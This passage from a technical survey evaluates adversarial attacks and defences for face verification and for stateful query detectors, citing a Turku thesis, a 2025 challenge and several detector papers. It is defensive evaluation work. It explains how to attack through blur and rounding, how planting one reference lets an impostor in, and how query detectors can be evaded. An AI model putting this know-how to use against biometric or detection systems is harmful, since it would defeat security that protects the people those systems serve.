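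In Mahmoudifar's experiment, PGD reversed 55.5% of all 400 decisions at $\varepsilon = 0.008$ and 66.0% at 0.010, the largest budget tested. The rate was still rising, with no sign of a plateau, but completing the check would have taken one more run at a very large budget.

**Swapped inputs.** If the score is symmetric, swapping the two images should change it by no more than rounding error. A bigger change usually means the program treats the branches differently, for example by resizing only one of the images. Perturbing the first image of (A, B) should likewise give the same result as perturbing the second image of (B, A), provided both runs start from the same noise. If it doesn't, one of the gradients is probably wrong. A likely cause in a two-input attack is a reference embedding that the program computed once and never updated.

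**Restarts and steps.** The success rate should change little if PGD runs from ten random starts instead of one, or for twice as many steps. If either change clearly raises the rate, as extra starts did for one of Mao and colleagues' classifiers, the attack hasn't converged and the true rate may be higher still.

Counting the images that the attack leaves unchanged is also a quick way to detect zero gradients, which flat losses and saturated sigmoids cause.

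An attack can pass all of these checks and still miss perturbations that a better method would find, so its success rate is only a lower bound on how often the defence can be defeated.

### When the system stores several references

Many systems keep several photographs or signatures for each person. Suppose the system stores $m$ references, $r_1$ to $r_m$, and accepts an input if it matches any of them. It then compares the smallest distance with the threshold:

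$$\min_j \, d(x, r_j) < \tau .$$

An impostor needs to match only one reference. The attacker can run a separate one-input attack against each and keep whichever gets closest. Someone who wants to avoid a match has to escape all of them with a single perturbation, so the problem doesn't split up in this way. The two objectives are

$$\text{impersonation: } \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, \min_j \, d(x + \delta, r_j), \qquad \text{dodging: } \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, \min_j \, d(x + \delta, r_j) .$$

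A dodging attack has to increase the distance to the nearest reference, which may change from step to step. Maximising the average distance instead can pick the wrong perturbation. With three references and a threshold of 1, a perturbation that produces distances of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6 has an average of 1.33, but the input still matches the first reference. A perturbation that produces distances of 1.05, 1.1 and 1.1 has an average of only 1.08, but the input matches none of the three.

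Comparing an input with several references can change success rates substantially. Suppose impersonation succeeds against each reference 10% of the time and dodging 90% of the time. With five references, independent outcomes and a system that accepts a match with any one of them, impersonation would succeed $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ of the time and dodging $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. Real outcomes are not independent, because photographs of one person usually have nearby embeddings. A perturbation that works against one photograph often works against others, so both rates should change less than in this example.

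As in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, each number of references needs its own threshold. More references require a stricter threshold, which makes impersonation harder again and dodging easier. A test that keeps the old threshold won't measure these effects.

Other matching rules change the attacker's task. If the system averages the stored embeddings into one, the attacker faces a single reference again. If it accepts only inputs that match every reference, impersonation becomes harder than dodging.

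The "any match" rule is dangerous when the attacker can also plant a reference. If one of five reference photographs is altered, an impostor can match that one and be accepted, even though the other four are unaltered. Altering one reference isn't enough for dodging, because the input must also fail to match the other four.

### Compression in the Turku thesis

Mahmoudifar's thesis also tested four simple defences that process both images before they reach the encoder. JPEG compression at quality 50 discards fine detail. A Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and colour reduction leaves 4 bits per colour value, or 16 levels. The table gives the share of the 400 pairs that the system classified correctly, with attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.010$ on the first image only.

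| Preprocessing | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44.25% | 34.00% |
| JPEG compression | 99.50% | 66.50% | 59.25% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.00% | 64.50% | 55.50% |
| Colour reduction | 99.00% | 58.25% | 51.75% |
| Median filter | 99.75% | 59.25% | 50.75% |

The top row shows 100% only because of how Mahmoudifar chose the pairs. Without any attack, JPEG compression caused errors on two of them. It also restored the correct result for about 100 of the 264 pairs that PGD had reversed.

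Mahmoudifar kept the original threshold for every defence, which could have distorted the comparison but probably had little effect. With JPEG compression, the mean similarity of clean genuine pairs fell only from 0.607 to 0.604, and that of impostor pairs rose from −0.009 to −0.005.

A bigger gap is that the defence results combine genuine and impostor pairs. Without a defence, the 34.0% is the average of 50.5% for genuine pairs and 17.5% for impostor pairs. The 59.25% under compression could be the average of 90% for genuine pairs and 28.5% for impostor pairs. Strangers would then still get through more than 70% of the time, and most of the improvement would have gone to legitimate users.

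The main limitation is that Mahmoudifar made the perturbations against the undefended system and compressed the images afterwards. PGD put some of its perturbation into fine detail because its objective didn't penalise that, and compression then removed it. An adaptive attack would optimise against the compressed image and favour coarser patterns that survive compression. Mahmoudifar acknowledges this, calls the results preliminary, and cites earlier work in which defences that had looked strong failed under adaptive attacks.

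To test a defence that blurs its inputs, the tester only has to add the blur to the attacked model, because blurring is a weighted average and the gradient passes through it exactly. JPEG compression and colour reduction both round numbers, and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. PGD run naively through either would return the image unchanged and make the defence look perfect. To avoid this, testers usually apply the real rounding when computing the score and ignore it when computing the gradient.

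The rounding itself protects less than one might expect. With 16 levels, a change of $\varepsilon = 0.010$ pushes fewer than one colour value in ten across a boundary, but each value that crosses moves about 13 times as far as it did before rounding, so the average size of the perturbation stays the same.

The 25-point gain from compression applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. It is best read as an upper limit for one who does, and nobody has measured how much of the gain would remain. The undefended baseline isn't a worst case either, because this version of PGD was fairly weak.

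### The 2025 face recognition challenge

A public competition tests many defences against the same attacks, which makes the entries comparable. Using the same attacks also means that the organisers usually prepare them before seeing the defences. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe such a competition in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. They made the adversarial images on a public ArcFace network and used them against every entry, so these were transfer attacks and none was adaptive.

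The private test set had 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 impostor pairs. The organisers used these to produce 44,000 dodging attacks with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two. Only two of the methods, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, use gradients. The others draw a grid of black lines over the face or corrupt the most significant bits of the pixel values, and neither is a small perturbation. PI-FGSM was also among the ten methods in the training material, although the organisers call the test attacks unseen.

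Tremoço and colleagues never mention altering both images in a test pair, and each pair they illustrate has one attacked image, on the left. There are exactly four times as many dodging attacks as genuine pairs, which fits either one or two altered images per pair and method. The challenge therefore appears to cover the top row of the six cases and gives no evidence about two-input attacks.

The table shows three of the four entries in the part of the challenge that tested recognition under attack. The fourth was a close variant of Gradient Ascent's first entry.

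| Entry | Equal error rate, no attack | Dodging success, PI-FGSM | Dodging success, SI-FGSM | Impersonation success, PI-FGSM | Impersonation success, SI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma: FaceNet with Gaussian blur | 4.11% | 40.63% | 14.00% | 19.84% | 6.10% |
| Gradient Ascent: image restoration before recognition | 12.90% | 27.57% | 20.81% | 13.87% | 10.86% |
| SaeidUCC: siamese network with PGD training | 39.24% | 41.15% | 41.30% | 46.82% | 47.08% |

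The siamese network came last, but the first column shows that it performed poorly even before any attack. Its equal error rate was already 39.24%, and guessing would give 50%. The two gradient-based dodging attacks raised the rate by only about half a point, to 39.74% and 39.78%. Much of the "attack success" may consist of pairs that the network would have got wrong anyway. Tremoço and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such pairs, and they don't give the thresholds behind the success rates. They take the network's last place as a sign that adversarial training depends heavily on its implementation and on the attacks it prepares for, but the poor baseline suggests a simpler explanation. The result is weak evidence for or against PGD training for siamese networks.

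The ranking used a robustness score, calculated as (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate). Random guessing would score about 0.25. The siamese network scored 0.239 overall and 0.264 against the grid of black lines, where it was the best of the four entries. Because this score can rank a nearly useless network first, the error rate on clean inputs needs to be reported with it.

Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation to every team's entry. Part of that difference comes from the grid and the corrupted bits, which they used only for dodging. With the two methods used for both, dodging was more successful against the other three entries, but impersonation was more successful against the siamese network. Impostor pairs were also the easier target in the Turku experiment. Without the thresholds, one can't tell how much of the disagreement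 comes from the encoders.

The winning entry used a Gaussian blur, and Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur with much of its resistance. They don't report results for the same network without the blur. The encoder was also the most accurate on clean pairs by a wide margin, so the results don't show how much of the resistance came from the blur and how much from the encoder's accuracy. As in Turku, nobody optimised the attack through the blur.

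### Detectors that compare queries

Some defences compare inputs to detect an attack in progress. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier may estimate its gradient by sending it many slightly different versions of an image and observing the outputs. These queries resemble each other far more than ordinary queries do.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this observation. An encoder turns each query into a vector of 256 numbers, and the detector stores the vectors for each account. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 nearest earlier ones and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack, and the service can close the account. The encoder is a siamese network in the sense used here. They trained it with a contrastive loss on pairs of images,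 which were either an image and a transformed copy, such as a rotated one, or two different images.

In this system the sender supplies both members of every pair and wants near-copies not to match. This is the case in the table where the pair is genuine and both inputs are changed. The usual budget matters little here because the sender doesn't have to keep each query within $\varepsilon$ of an original, but the queries must still reveal enough about the classifier for the attack to work. A test therefore has to run the whole attack, not just an attack on the encoder, and report whether it succeeded, how many queries it took and how often the detector caught it.

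Chen and colleagues first ran two existing attacks on CIFAR-10 without adapting them. Both succeeded every time. One needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, while the other needed 14,720 and set off 288. If each detection closes an account, even the second attack uses up hundreds of accounts for one adversarial image.

Those counts are almost exactly the maximum possible, but they cover only a small share of the attack queries. The detector clears its memory after each detection and needs 50 more queries before it can judge another, so it can flag at most one query in 51. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a rival detector, criticises the same design for flagging so few attack queries, which leaves room for a persistent attacker with many accounts. Testers should report the share of attack queries flagged as well as the number of detections, and what happens to the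 memory after each detection.

*Blacklight* also objects that training the encoder is too complex for anything but small collections. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, later trained one on ImageNet photographs to catch people who misuse an image classifier for their own tasks, such as sorting medical images. Their detector raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms. When the attacker prepared the attack on another network and sent far fewer queries, the range was 68% to 89%.

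Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder behind these results to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same class, but it was right only 62.6% to 64.0% of the time. The detector still worked, probably because almost any encoder places near-copies of an image close together. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector works, and a worse one to how well it withstands an attacker who tries to keep near-copies apart. Zheng and colleagues name the lack of a test against such an adaptive attacker as the main limitation of their study.

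Chen and colleagues ran adaptive tests and found that attackers who knew about the detector could weaken it but not defeat it. However, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that newer adaptive attacks get past this kind of detector, which compares a new query with each earlier one. A result from 2019 or 2022 therefore can't replace a test against current attacks.

False alarms should also be tested on realistic traffic. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million harmless queries a day would already get a thousand false alarms. Real traffic is also less varied than a shuffled image collection. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of a surveillance camera, whose successive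 frames look nearly identical.

Their own detector adds a second step for such cases. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence values should show a pattern over time that camera frames lack. On mixtures of harmless and malicious queries, Lee and colleagues report that it found all the attacks with a false alarm rate of 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. The mixtures were deliberately difficult, so these rates aren't comparable with the 0.1% on shuffled images. A 6% false alarm rate would still be a heavy burden on a busy service.

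Lee and colleagues also distinguish the similarity a detector is meant to measure from the approximation it computes, which requires less computation. The two can differ on queries chosen by an attacker, so a test has to compare them on such queries as well as on ordinary images. The test should also cover attack queries that are spread across several accounts or mixed with harmless queries, since their threat model includes both.

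Even a perfect detector of this kind misses an attacker who sends no series of queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial image entirely on their own computer, and the service receives only the finished image. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and combine their detector with a classifier trained to resist transferred perturbations.
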